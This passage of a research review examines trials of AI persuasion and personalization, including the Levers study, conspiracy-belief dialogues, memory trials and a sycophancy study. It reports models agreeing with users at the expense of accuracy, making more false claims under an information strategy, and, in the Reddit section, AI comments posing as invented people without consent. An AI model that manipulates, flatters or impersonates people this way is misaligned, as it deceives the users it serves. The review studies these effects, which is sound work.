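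*Sensed but Not Told*, introduced earlier, used physiological data instead. Its 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size while they talked with GPT-4 Turbo about opinions they held. These data describe a person's state at that moment, so using them is closer to responsiveness than to trait-based targeting. If the nurse's pulse jumped when the chatbot mentioned longer journeys, the model could react before she replied.

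Each participant had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes. The model received the readings in two of them, but the equipment looked the same in all four. In the first half of the session, when participants did not know that the model could have the readings, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had them and 2.33 when it didn't, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across the whole session, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale when it had the readings (0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved towards its side in 25 of 47 conversations with readings and 12 of 46 without.

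The readings came with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and the researchers removed both together. In a preliminary test, judges saw adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of their assessments when the model had both readings and instructions, in 15.1% when it had only instructions, and in 2.8% when it had only readings. *Sensed but Not Told* therefore shows that the readings and instructions together changed the conversations, but not that the readings were accurate enough to reveal what anyone felt.

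The model's style changed too. With the readings, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them. Making more assertions and asking fewer questions may make a speaker more convincing, whatever the speaker knows about the listener. Giving the model another person's readings, with the same instructions, would test this. If opinions moved just as far, accurate information about the listener could not explain the shift.

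### The same arguments in different words

Yazan and colleagues held the arguments constant, which makes it easier to see how personal details change the way those arguments are presented. Their 407 British participants read about Harborview, an invented city considering a flood barrier. A panel of experts recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, both before and after talking with an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks.

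Some participants got the personal analogies described earlier, introduced with a phrase such as "Let me explain it based on your background". Independently of this, some got a warm assistant that greeted them, praised their questions and used emojis. The plain assistant, which had a neutral tone and no personal analogies, was the most persuasive of the four versions. Participants lost about 7 points less confidence in the experts when the assistant added only personal context or only warmth than they did with the plain version. The assistant with both was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.285).

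The effect of personal context therefore depended on the assistant's tone. The estimates imply a drop of 7 points with a neutral assistant and a gain of about 4 with a warm one, for an average drop of between 1 and 2 points. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may suit a warm assistant but seem out of place from a neutral one. They also note that the tailored answers were about 21 words longer and that the extra words were not about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments.

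Participants in the tailored groups knew in advance that the assistant would use their background. Seeing it announce this tailoring may have made them suspicious, so covert tailoring might have worked better. The experiment is a good test of visible tailoring, such as telling a gardener that flood risk is like planning for frost. It is a weaker guide to the effects of a model choosing arguments to suit a person without saying so, as GPT-4 may have done in the debates.

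A 2026 experiment in *Scientific Reports* tested whether a chatbot's recommendation is more persuasive when its wording fits a person's moral values, according to *L'intelligenza artificiale ha imparato come convincerci*, a post on beppegrillo.it, the blog of the Italian comedian and politician Beppe Grillo. The experiment used Moral Foundations Theory, which describes people by the moral values they rely on, such as loyalty or fairness. The post reports that people were more likely to accept a recommendation worded to fit their values, and more willing to pay for the service. The effect was stronger among people with firmer political convictions.

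The baseline wording fitted the person's values less well, so the result is ambiguous in the same way as those for the personality advertisements. beppegrillo.it gives no sample size or effect sizes, so this account is weak evidence about the personalization gain. It does suggest that a recommendation's wording can affect a commercial decision even when the substance stays roughly the same.

### Trust, reliance and feeling understood

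A personalized conversation might make people trust the model more, follow its advice more often or feel that it understands them. These effects are distinct from a change in opinion, and the trials show that one can occur without the other. In the flood-barrier experiment, participants clearly noticed the personal context, and it changed their confidence in the experts. But it had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the assistant's competence or how comfortable they felt relying on it.

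The results differed again for reliance, which Yazan and colleagues define as following the AI's advice in a decision. Of the people who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking with the assistant, depending on the version. Neither personal context nor warmth had a detectable effect on this share. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it, so ordinary second thoughts are unlikely to explain most of the switches to rejection. Even with no information about its users, the assistant turned more than half of those who had first approved the budget against the experts' recommendation. The decision had no real consequences and concerned a fictional city that people knew little about, so this figure may be higher than it would be for a decision about their own home.

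Participants who rated the assistant as more competent lost more confidence in the experts, while those who reported more emotional trust in it lost less. These are correlations, and the researchers measured trust after the decision, so some people may have rated the assistant as competent because it had already convinced them.

The headset study also found a gap between impressions and opinions. After participants learned about the sensing, ratings of persuasiveness fell, and the advantage of having the readings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but the amount that opinions moved showed no matching fall. Everyone learned about the sensing halfway through, so fatigue or practice could explain part of the drop in ratings. One participant said the chatbot's points were valid but that a strong prior opinion had kept them from changing their mind.

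People in the moral-values experiment more often felt that the chatbot had understood them, and beppegrillo.it reports that this feeling made the recommendation more effective. A correlation between feeling understood and accepting the recommendation would not be enough to show this, because people may feel understood by a system that recommends something they already want. If feeling understood does cause people to accept advice, a tutor that shows it understands a student's difficulty would gain some of the same influence. It would then be harder to restrict personalized persuasion without affecting teaching.

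### What samples of this size can detect

The table gives the smallest effect that each trial had about an 80% chance of detecting. The figures for Yazan and colleagues are their own calculation converted into points. The others are rough estimates from the published intervals or group sizes, and the one for Timm and colleagues does not account for the same people taking part in every condition.

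| Trial | Comparison | Sample | Observed difference | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 with and without data | 150 per group | +49% in odds | +84% in odds |
| Timm and colleagues | Combined method and human text | 33 people | 19 percentage points more people moved | About 33 percentage points |
| Yazan and colleagues | Neutral assistant with and without personal context | About 100 per group | −7 points out of 100 | About 9.5 points |
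| *Sensed but Not Told* | With and without body readings | 24 people | +0.57 on a seven-point scale | About 0.7 |

All four observed differences are smaller than the trials could reliably detect. If personal data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, an experiment the size of the debate trial, with 150 people per group, would produce a significant result only about 45% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 350 people per group. A result of P = 0.07 is therefore unsurprising whether the true gain is 49% or considerably smaller.

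The trials in the table could not distinguish much smaller gains from zero. For example, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found an average gain from personalization of 0.43 points out of 100 in a large trial of political conversations. Detecting a gain of that size would take about 19,000 people per group, given the 15-point standard deviation assumed earlier. The trials in the table also measured opinions right after the conversation, so they can't show whether a small initial gain would grow or fade.

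In small samples, the estimates that reach significance also tend to overstate the true effect. The standard error for personal context in the flood-barrier experiment was 3.3 points, so an estimate had to reach about 6.5 points to count as significant. If the true effect were 2 points, every significant estimate would be more than three times its size. The 7-point loss is only just past that threshold, and the true loss is probably smaller. The headset study's 0.57-point shift in opinion may also be too large, since its interval begins at 0.06, barely above zero.

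For GPT-4 in the debates, the intervals make a substantial loss from having personal data unlikely, but are compatible with anything from no gain to more than doubled odds. In Harborview, a gain from personal context is unlikely for the neutral assistant, but a gain of around 10 points remains possible for the warm one. The two trials differ in model, topic and kind of data, and in whether people knew about the tailoring, so their opposite results don't contradict each other.

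## Trials that compare personal data with live replies and with information

Hackenburg and colleagues' study of the "levers" of political persuasion was large enough to detect small gains that the trials in the last two sections would probably have missed. Its three rounds of experiments had 76,977 participants in total, or 42,357 different people, since some took part more than once. The researchers also varied the model, its instructions and its training, so the Levers study can show how much personal data adds and how that compares with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

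### Three ways of giving a model personal data

The researchers decided at random whether each conversation would use personal data, and they supplied the data in three ways.

The simplest method of personalization was to add a person's starting opinion and written reasons to the model's instructions. Suppose the retired nurse gave the hospital merger 35 out of 100 and wrote that her husband couldn't travel any further for dialysis. A model with personal data would have her score and reason from the start, while a model without it would have to get them from the conversation.

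The second method was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples. The researchers used 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study. About half included the person's opinion and reasons, and nine other facts such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. The model could then learn how this information had been used in successful conversations.

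The third method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to score possible replies. At each turn, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the reward model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. In half of the conversations, the reward model also received the personal data.

Across all methods and studies, personal data added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). The gain is probably real, but it is only about a twentieth of the 8.5-point effect the models had without the data.

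The paper's supplement breaks this average into eleven estimates for different studies and kinds of model. They range from −0.20 to +0.94 points, and four are statistically significant. A standard test on the published figures suggests that estimates this uncertain would vary about this much even if the true gain were the same everywhere. The four estimates involving a reward model average about 0.67 points, and the other seven average about 0.36. Richer data or better selection may help a little, but chance could easily explain that difference too.

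These figures come from a later manuscript of the paper. Its main results, including the gain from personal data, match those in the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, and minor estimates differ only in the second decimal place. The larger change is in the abstract, where the researchers no longer describe their results as "contrary to popular concerns". In the later manuscript's discussion, they accept that personalization makes AI persuasion more effective and add that small effects can matter at scale.

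### Larger gains from other changes

The table compares personal data with the other changes that the Levers study tested. The last column gives the persuasive effect before each change.

| Change | Gain in points (95% interval) | Effect before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Adding personal data | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) | 8.5 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 (1.45 to 4.43) | 6.1 |
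| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 (2.55 to 4.65) | 6.9 |
| Instructions to use information | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 8.3 |
| Reward model, open-source models | 2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) | 9.8 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | 10.6 |

Conversation made the largest difference. The gain with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, which the paper describes as 41%, but it is about 48% of the 6.1-point baseline the paper gives. The advantage seems to have been short-lived. A month later, participants who had talked with GPT-4o were 3.17 points above the control group, and those who had only read its message were 3.00 points above. These later estimates are uncertain enough to allow for a difference of nearly two points in either direction.

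The reward model helped small models most. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-source model that can run on a laptop, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, an increase of 51%. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations did not, by itself, significantly increase persuasion.

Bigger models were more persuasive on average, but a developer's own training could matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which the researchers believe is the same size.

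The researchers also gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies at random. An instruction to present facts and evidence increased persuasion by 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The two strategies that relied most on learning about the other person did worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing, which explores someone's values and then argues for the policy in those terms, reduced persuasion by 0.78 points. Deep canvassing, which asks open questions and listens before arguing, reduced it by 1.53 points.

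Learning about people may still be useful. In the third study, models using these two strategies made about two factual claims per conversation, compared with four under the basic instruction, and this loss of content may have outweighed the benefit of fitting the message to the person. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that such strategies may work better for human persuaders, because people may see an AI as less empathetic.

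### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues explain much of this pattern by information density, which they define as the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. "The hospital left 30 night shifts unfilled last month" would count, but "patients deserve better" would not. GPT-4o counted the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

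Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more (correlation 0.77), and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of attitude change. The interval around the correlation is very wide (0.09 to 0.99) because the analysis covers only eight strategies. In a separate analysis of all the experimental conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

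These figures don't show that adding claims causes persuasion, because the researchers randomized the instructions and not the number of claims. The information strategy also told the model to use analogies, answer common misconceptions and choose facts that the person was unlikely to know. Following those instructions requires assumptions about the audience, as writing any generic message does, so persuading with information still involves audience modelling.

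The number of claims doesn't explain every result. In the third study, a strategy that emphasized how many other people supported the policy produced 12 claims per conversation, against 4 under the basic instruction, but was 0.91 points less persuasive. In open-source models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation and increased persuasion by 2.32 points. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for only about a third of a point, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as better arguments or replies that suited the conversation.

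As the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Fact-checking rated 62% of claims as accurate when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the information strategy, compared with 78% when it used the other strategies. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since one large model, Llama-3.1-405B, became no more persuasive when the researchers prompted it to use fabricated information.

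### Why Argyle and colleagues found no gain from conversation

The Levers study found a clear advantage for conversation, but Argyle and colleagues did not. They ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and another on political topics in schools, with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial view unless that view was neutral. The microtargeted message, one of the four treatments described earlier, drew on participants' answers about their religion, income, occupation, party and similar matters. In the two conversation treatments, GPT-4 either argued directly or conducted a "motivational interview", a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. Control groups read or chatted about board games.

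Opinions generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points whichever method GPT-4 used, but the motivational interview on immigration had no clear effect. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the generic message would be weakest and the motivational interview strongest, but the interview was often the weakest of the four.

GPT-4 had the participant's personal data in both kinds of conversation, so this experiment didn't test conversation alone. Comparing the conversations with a generic message shows the combined effect of live replies and personal data. The null result is more striking because these two supposed advantages produced no clear gain even together.

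The information in the conversations may explain part of the difference from the Levers study. GPT-4 was not allowed to introduce new arguments in the motivational interview, and one-sentence summaries of its texts showed largely the same content in every condition. If conversation persuades mainly by letting a model present more arguments and evidence, an experiment that keeps the content similar will remove most of conversation's advantage. The summaries can't confirm this explanation, because they give only the main argument and don't show how many facts each text used.

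The length of the treatments may also help explain why the results differ. Participants in both studies had about the same number of turns, but those in the Levers study spent an average of nine minutes talking, while Argyle and colleagues report that their treatments lasted from seconds to a few minutes. The Levers study also used newer models and mostly British issues, and some of its participants already agreed with the model's position.

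The two studies may not disagree as much as they seem to. In the Levers study, conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a single message. If the same proportion held for a message with a 3-point effect, conversation would add 1.5 points. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. A trial of this size could therefore easily miss a proportional advantage as large as the one in the Levers study.

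### Conversations that answer a person's own reasons

The best-known evidence that AI can persuade people through conversation comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024. They asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each person's theory over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

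The model tailored its arguments to what people said they believed and why. Someone who says the US government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, and gives as a reason that "jet fuel can't melt steel", needs an explanation of how steel weakens well below its melting point. Someone who points to the collapse of a third building needs a different explanation. Their ages and personalities don't determine which answer is relevant. This kind of tailoring is much closer to responsiveness, or to a tutor correcting a misconception, than to trait-based targeting.

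Follow-up experiments changed one factor at a time. In *Just the Facts*, a 2025 preprint, Costello and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when they told the model to persuade without factual evidence. In another experiment, with 955 people, the effect did not differ significantly by whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert, or by whether the model used a human-like tone.

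These results suggest that evidence is necessary, but they don't show whether it must address the person's own reasons. A model that can't mention facts can't explain how heat affects steel, for example, so removing facts also removes answers to those reasons. An experimenter could separate the two by letting the model use facts freely but hiding the person's reasons from it. If belief fell as far as it does when the model has those reasons, a good general rebuttal would be enough.

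### Expert humans and a slower model

People can also adapt to replies, so comparing models with skilled people helps to show whether models have some special ability to do so. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models and skilled people could change opinions on ten British policies. It is the current version of the study of canvassers and debaters mentioned in the previous section. It used six models in all, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with the information strategy from the Levers study. The table gives effects relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

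| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. For the coaching, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them, and they could see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, an increase that could be due to chance.

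The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The constrained AI waited an average of 92 seconds and wrote about 51 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The unconstrained AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the constrained one, although their conversations had about the same number of turns.

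The AI lost its lead over the debaters when it had to write as slowly as they did. If it had been much better than them at reading people, it should have kept some of that lead, so a large advantage of that kind seems unlikely, though the interval allows for one of up to 1.6 points. The AI also had more turns in which to adapt, 6.4 on average against 4.7 for the debaters.

But the constraint doesn't isolate the effect of information. A 300-word reply can answer three objections in detail, while a 50-word reply may have room for only one, so shortening the replies also limits how responsive they can be. The 92-second wait may also have bored people. Persuasion wasn't proportional to length either, since the constrained AI kept about 70% of the effect with less than a fifth of the words. Multiplying words per reply by turns gives roughly 330 words per conversation for the constrained AI and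 1,900 for the unconstrained one.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded changed the AI's lead over humans. Only two clearly did, neither of them demographic. The lead was larger among people who started out less favourable to the policy, perhaps because they had more room to move. It was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 among those who knew more. What people already think and know might therefore predict how far they will move better than their age or party does, but that wouldn't show that different people need different arguments.

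### What the 0.43 points leave out

The 0.43 points in the Levers study measure what personal data adds to what a model already learns about a person from the conversation, so they don't show that audience modelling hardly matters for persuasion. The study compared models that had personal data with models that lacked it, but both received everything the person typed. The instructions for the information strategy, for example, were to respond to "the user's specific statements and questions" whether or not the model had the data. Similarly, in Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 received its opponents' arguments even when it didn't have their profiles.

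Overlap between the two sources could hide a larger effect. Suppose that knowing about the dialysis makes a model 2 points more persuasive with the nurse. A model given her written reason can use it from its first message. A model without it learns about the dialysis from her second reply and still gains 1.6 points. The experiment would then record a gain of only 0.4 points, even though knowing about the dialysis adds 2.

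Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from demographic data in single messages, and neither did Argyle and colleagues. If personal data adds little in conversation because it overlaps with what people reveal in their replies, it should help more in single messages, where they can't reply. These results therefore count against the idea that conversation hides a large benefit from knowing someone's age or party. They are weaker evidence about people's reasons for their views, which are more useful to a persuader, because neither trial supplied them. The Levers study gave reasons to half of the models that wrote single messages, but its pooled estimate covers only conversations. About 1,000 people in its third study read a single message, which is enough to detect only gains of roughly 2.7 points or more.

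The reward model may also have used information about individuals, even without personal data, because it chose each reply by predicting from the conversation so far what would persuade that person. It was trained partly to predict what the person would write next. Some of its 2.32-point gain could therefore come from audience modelling, although the paper counts it as an effect of training. The gain could equally come from choosing replies that would work better on anyone.

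Conversation added 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5 to the effect of a static message, which couldn't react to the reader. That was about a third of the total effect in each case. If everything else about conversation either helps or makes no difference, responsiveness can't have added much more than these 3 or 4 points.

That condition might not hold. Argyle and colleagues note that people often argue back when they meet information against their views. Typing objections to a chatbot could strengthen those objections, and responsive replies might then be worth more than 4 points because they also have to overcome that resistance. Conversation could instead make people feel heard, so that they argue back less. Deep canvassing and motivational interviewing both try to do this, and both did poorly, but they also offered fewer arguments.

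More information probably explains only part of the advantage. In the second conversations of the first Levers study, GPT-4o made about three factual claims on average. At 0.30 points per claim, these would account for about 0.9 of the 2.94 points even if a single message contained no claims, leaving about 2 points for other causes. This calculation is rough, because it applies an average across strategies to a different comparison, and because a good argument need not contain a checkable fact. Extra time could also matter, since people spent nine minutes in conversation and could read a 200-word message in about one. But responsiveness remains a plausible cause of a gain several times larger than 0.43 points.

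### Replaying someone else's replies

Neither the Levers study nor the trials by Argyle and colleagues separated responsiveness from the other features of conversation. A trial could do so by giving some participants replies that a model had written for someone else.

Suppose the nurse talks with a live model about the merger. Another participant, a man who also rated the merger 35, believes he is having the same kind of conversation. He types replies, but the system ignores them and sends him the messages the model wrote for the nurse, in the same order and with the same delays. Both people read the same messages, so across many such matched pairs, the average difference in attitude change between the two groups would measure the value of having replies written for oneself.

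The replayed replies may not fit what the participant says. If the man asks about parking and receives an answer about dialysis, he may decide that the chatbot is broken. The replayed conversation would then persuade him less because it confused him, much as a mismatched message can do worse than a generic one. To reduce the problem, the researchers could tell everyone that the chatbot sends some prepared messages and may not answer every point. They could also remove direct references to the other person's words and ask participants whether the replies made sense. A further group could read a series of messages that a model had written in advance for the general public. If that group changed their views more than the replay group did, the mismatched replies were reducing persuasion, and the researchers should compare the live conversations with the prepared series instead.

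A trial could test how specific the replies need to be by giving some participants replies written for a person with the same opinion, and others replies written for a person who also gave the same main reason for it. If replies matched on the reason persuaded people as well as live conversation did, a persuader would need only a good set of answers to common objections. If live conversation still persuaded more, the details of what each person said would matter.

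The same experiment could test whether the benefits of personal data and live replies overlap. A model would write for each participant either live or in advance, and either with or without the person's opinion and reasons. If the data added 2 points to the effect of messages written in advance but 0.4 points in live conversation, the gain in the Levers study would be small mostly because models can learn much of the same information by talking to people. If the data added 0.4 points in both cases, the gain would be small because the data themselves have little effect. With the 15-point standard deviation assumed earlier, detecting a 1-point difference between two groups would take about 3,500 people in each. Detecting a 1-point difference between the data's effect in live conversation and its effect in prepared messages would take about twice as many people in each of the four groups, or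 some 28,000 in total, which is a large trial but smaller than the Levers study.

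## Repeated use, memory and field settings

In most trials so far, people talked to a model for only a few minutes and then answered a questionnaire. An assistant with memory can gather information about someone for much longer. If the retired nurse talks to one every evening, within a week it may have stored details about her husband's dialysis, her old ward and an argument with her sister. She may also have come to trust it by then, which could happen even if it stored nothing. Separating the effect of memory from the effect of this trust requires comparing assistants with and without memory over the same number of days.

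### Google DeepMind's five-day trial

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) made that comparison at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*. Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The topics ranged from what makes a relationship healthy to how to plan a difficult conversation. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished all five sessions and passed at least one attention check.

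Everyone first completed a survey, which took a median of 26 minutes and asked about their personality, values, politics, hobbies, work and recent life events. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots. The unpersonalized one kept nothing between sessions. The memory-based one received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, updated each night. The survey-based one received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from the survey answers. The last two also had instructions to use personal details subtly and only where relevant.

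The trial measured things that might make later persuasion easier, such as closeness and willingness to take advice. It did not measure attitude change, because the chatbots had no position to argue for. In the table, the daily change is the effect of each further session, and the last two columns compare the personalized chatbots with the unpersonalized one.

| Outcome | Daily change | Memory | Survey profile |
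|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | +0.03, not significant | +0.06, not significant |
| Perceived competence | +0.14 | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 | −0.34 on the first day | −0.39 on the first day |
| Personal disclosures counted in messages | +0.16 | +0.30, borderline | Not significant |

The contrast is clearest for closeness, which rose by 0.15 points a day, or about 0.6 points between the first session and the fifth. The published figures imply that neither form of personalization added more than about 0.3 points on average, and the best estimates are close to zero. Participants had noticed the personalization, since they rated both personalized chatbots as much better informed about them. Teeny and Matz's objection to the GPT-4 trial, that it had barely personalized anything, therefore doesn't apply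 here.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute the daily rise to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the topic also changed each day, and planning a difficult conversation may bring people closer to a chatbot than describing an ideal friendship does. The study also had no control group that went without a chatbot for the week. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable because the researchers randomized it.

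### Advice, reliance and disclosure

Personalization's clearest effect on advice-taking came after the first session, when people with either personalized chatbot were less willing to take its advice than people with the unpersonalized one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people find a chatbot presumptuous if it appears to know them when they have only just started using it. But the memory-based chatbot had no memories on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that the chatbots' instructions may have caused the difference. Only the personalized chatbots were told to match the user's tone and emotional intensity.

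Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, and fastest in the survey group, whose gap had roughly halved by the fifth day. A one-session trial would therefore have shown the survey profile reducing the chatbot's influence by more than a five-session trial would. The loss might eventually become a gain if the trend continued, but five data points are too few to show whether it would.

After the last session, Akbulut and colleagues tested over-reliance with an unrelated task. The chatbot suggested alternative uses for a household item, some of them impossible, and participants believed that their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. Personalization had no detectable effect on how many impossible suggestions people accepted. People who had used the memory-based chatbot accepted more plausible suggestions than the unpersonalized group, by about 0.5 on average (P = 0.027),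 but this was one of many exploratory results, and it doesn't show over-reliance because those suggestions were good ones.

People described their conversations as deeper and more intimate as the week went on, whichever chatbot they used. But the disclosures of personal information in their messages increased faster with the memory-based chatbot, though they may not have noticed. That chatbot received an average of 3.34 disclosures per session and the unpersonalized one 3.04, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.052). If this difference is real, memory could create a feedback loop in which people reveal more to a chatbot that remembers, giving it more to use.

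By the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Personalization did not increase their comfort with chatbots. In the unpersonalized and memory groups, comfort with asking other people fell over the week, while in the survey group comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that a chatbot that draws on a bank of survey answers feels more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a friend.

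A longer trial also found that memory had little effect on most outcomes. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults for repeated conversations over several weeks. They mainly varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, using steering vectors, which adjust a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a chosen behaviour. Personalization, meaning access to earlier chats, was a secondary factor.

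As Akbulut and colleagues summarize the results, memory did not make the chatbot more engaging or likeable and had no detectable effect on users' social and emotional health. It did make people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and to think that AI systems in general are conscious. This could matter for persuasion, because people may give more weight to a friend's opinion than to a tool's output. To test this, the researchers would have needed the chatbot to argue for something at the end.

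### When personal information makes a model agree more

In the persuasion trials, researchers told the model which position to defend. An everyday assistant usually has no such instruction, and personal information about the user might instead make it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave each model the same prompt with and without a short description of an invented user's age, education, personality and similar traits, and did not tell the models how to use the description. GPT-4o-mini then compared the paired answers without being told what to prefer, judging for instance which was more emotionally validating.

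The invented users helped isolate the effect of personal information. Kelley and Riedl drew each trait at random and randomly assigned the 500 resulting descriptions to prompts, so differences could not come from anxious people asking different questions. They also kept paired answers similar in length. In further tests, neither extra text in the prompt nor demographic facts alone appeared to explain the results, so the fuller description, including personality, seems to have been necessary.

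Personal information made the models warmer and more hesitant in general, but its effect on the substance of their answers varied:

| Task | Effect on the substance |
|---|---|
| Personal advice | Accepted the user's framing of the problem less often |
| Judging a user whom other people had found at fault | No detectable change |
| Debate | More open to the user's position |
| Factual questions | No systematic increase in sycophancy |

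Kelley and Riedl attribute this pattern to the model's role. An adviser can use personal information to diagnose a problem. If the nurse asks how to make her sister apologize, a note that she avoids conflict might prompt a question about whether she has told her sister what was wrong. In a debate between equals, the same information may make the relationship more prominent and disagreement riskier. They suggest that models learn both patterns from human writing.

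However, these tasks differed in their setup and measures as well as in the model's role. The advice questions came from internet forums, while in the debates the model first defended an assigned position and then met a user who disagreed with it. A cleaner test would keep the question and the user the same and change only whether the model is asked to act as an adviser or a debating partner.

The researchers also ran ten-round debates between two copies of a Qwen3 model. The copy defending a position abandoned it significantly more often when its opponent drew on invented personal experience than when its opponent made generic challenges. Personal stories are a different kind of argument and also give information about the speaker, so either difference could have caused the change.

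No people took part, so the study can't show how such agreement affects a user's opinions. But it suggests an effect that persuasion trials would miss. If the nurse already opposes the hospital merger and her assistant agrees a little more each week, her score may stay at 35 out of 100 while she becomes more certain of her view and less willing to hear the other side. A trial that measures movement towards a position the researchers chose would record no gain from personalization.

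### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Participants in all these trials had agreed to take part in research. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of ChangeMyView without their consent. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and they can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view. The researchers posted AI-written comments from accounts that looked human and counted the deltas these comments received.

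The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Generic comments responded only to the post. For personalized comments, another model first estimated the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier Reddit activity. A third group came from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

According to a preliminary summary, about 18% of the personalized comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of the generic comments, 9% of those from the specially trained model and 3% of human comments. The researchers emphasized that AI comments did three to six times better than human ones, but the comparison between 18% and 17% is more important for judging personalization. Even with 500 comments in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be nearly five percentage points either way, so personalization could have had no benefit or a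 substantial one.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and none of the posters had consented. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a survivor of sexual assault and a trauma counsellor. Reddit threatened legal action, the summary went offline, and the university said the researchers would not publish their findings.

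Without a full paper or data, nobody outside the team can check the counts. The comparison with human commenters is particularly weak, because the researchers did not assign people and models to posts at random. People also write on the forum for many reasons, sometimes in a single line, while the models' comments were meant to earn deltas. The invented identities could also have helped the models, since claims of personal experience are hard to dispute.

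The experiment provides some evidence that AI arguments can persuade people who don't think they are in a study. However, these people were unusual in having asked strangers to change their minds. A delta records only what they said in public that day, and whether they still held the new view a month later is unknown.

### Why large effects in studies may not appear outside them

A central reason to expect AI persuasion to matter less in practice than in experiments is that most people do not ask to have their minds changed. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that models can persuade people but argues that getting their attention is harder. Experiments pay people to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign has to find people who are willing to. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political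 opinions* reports the same caveat from the Levers study's researchers, that people may not be willing to hold long, effortful conversations about politics.

If a hypothetical conversation moved opinions by 10 points but only one voter in a hundred had it, the average shift across all voters would be 0.1 points. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) makes a broader version of this argument, predicting that most people will continue to read little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits.

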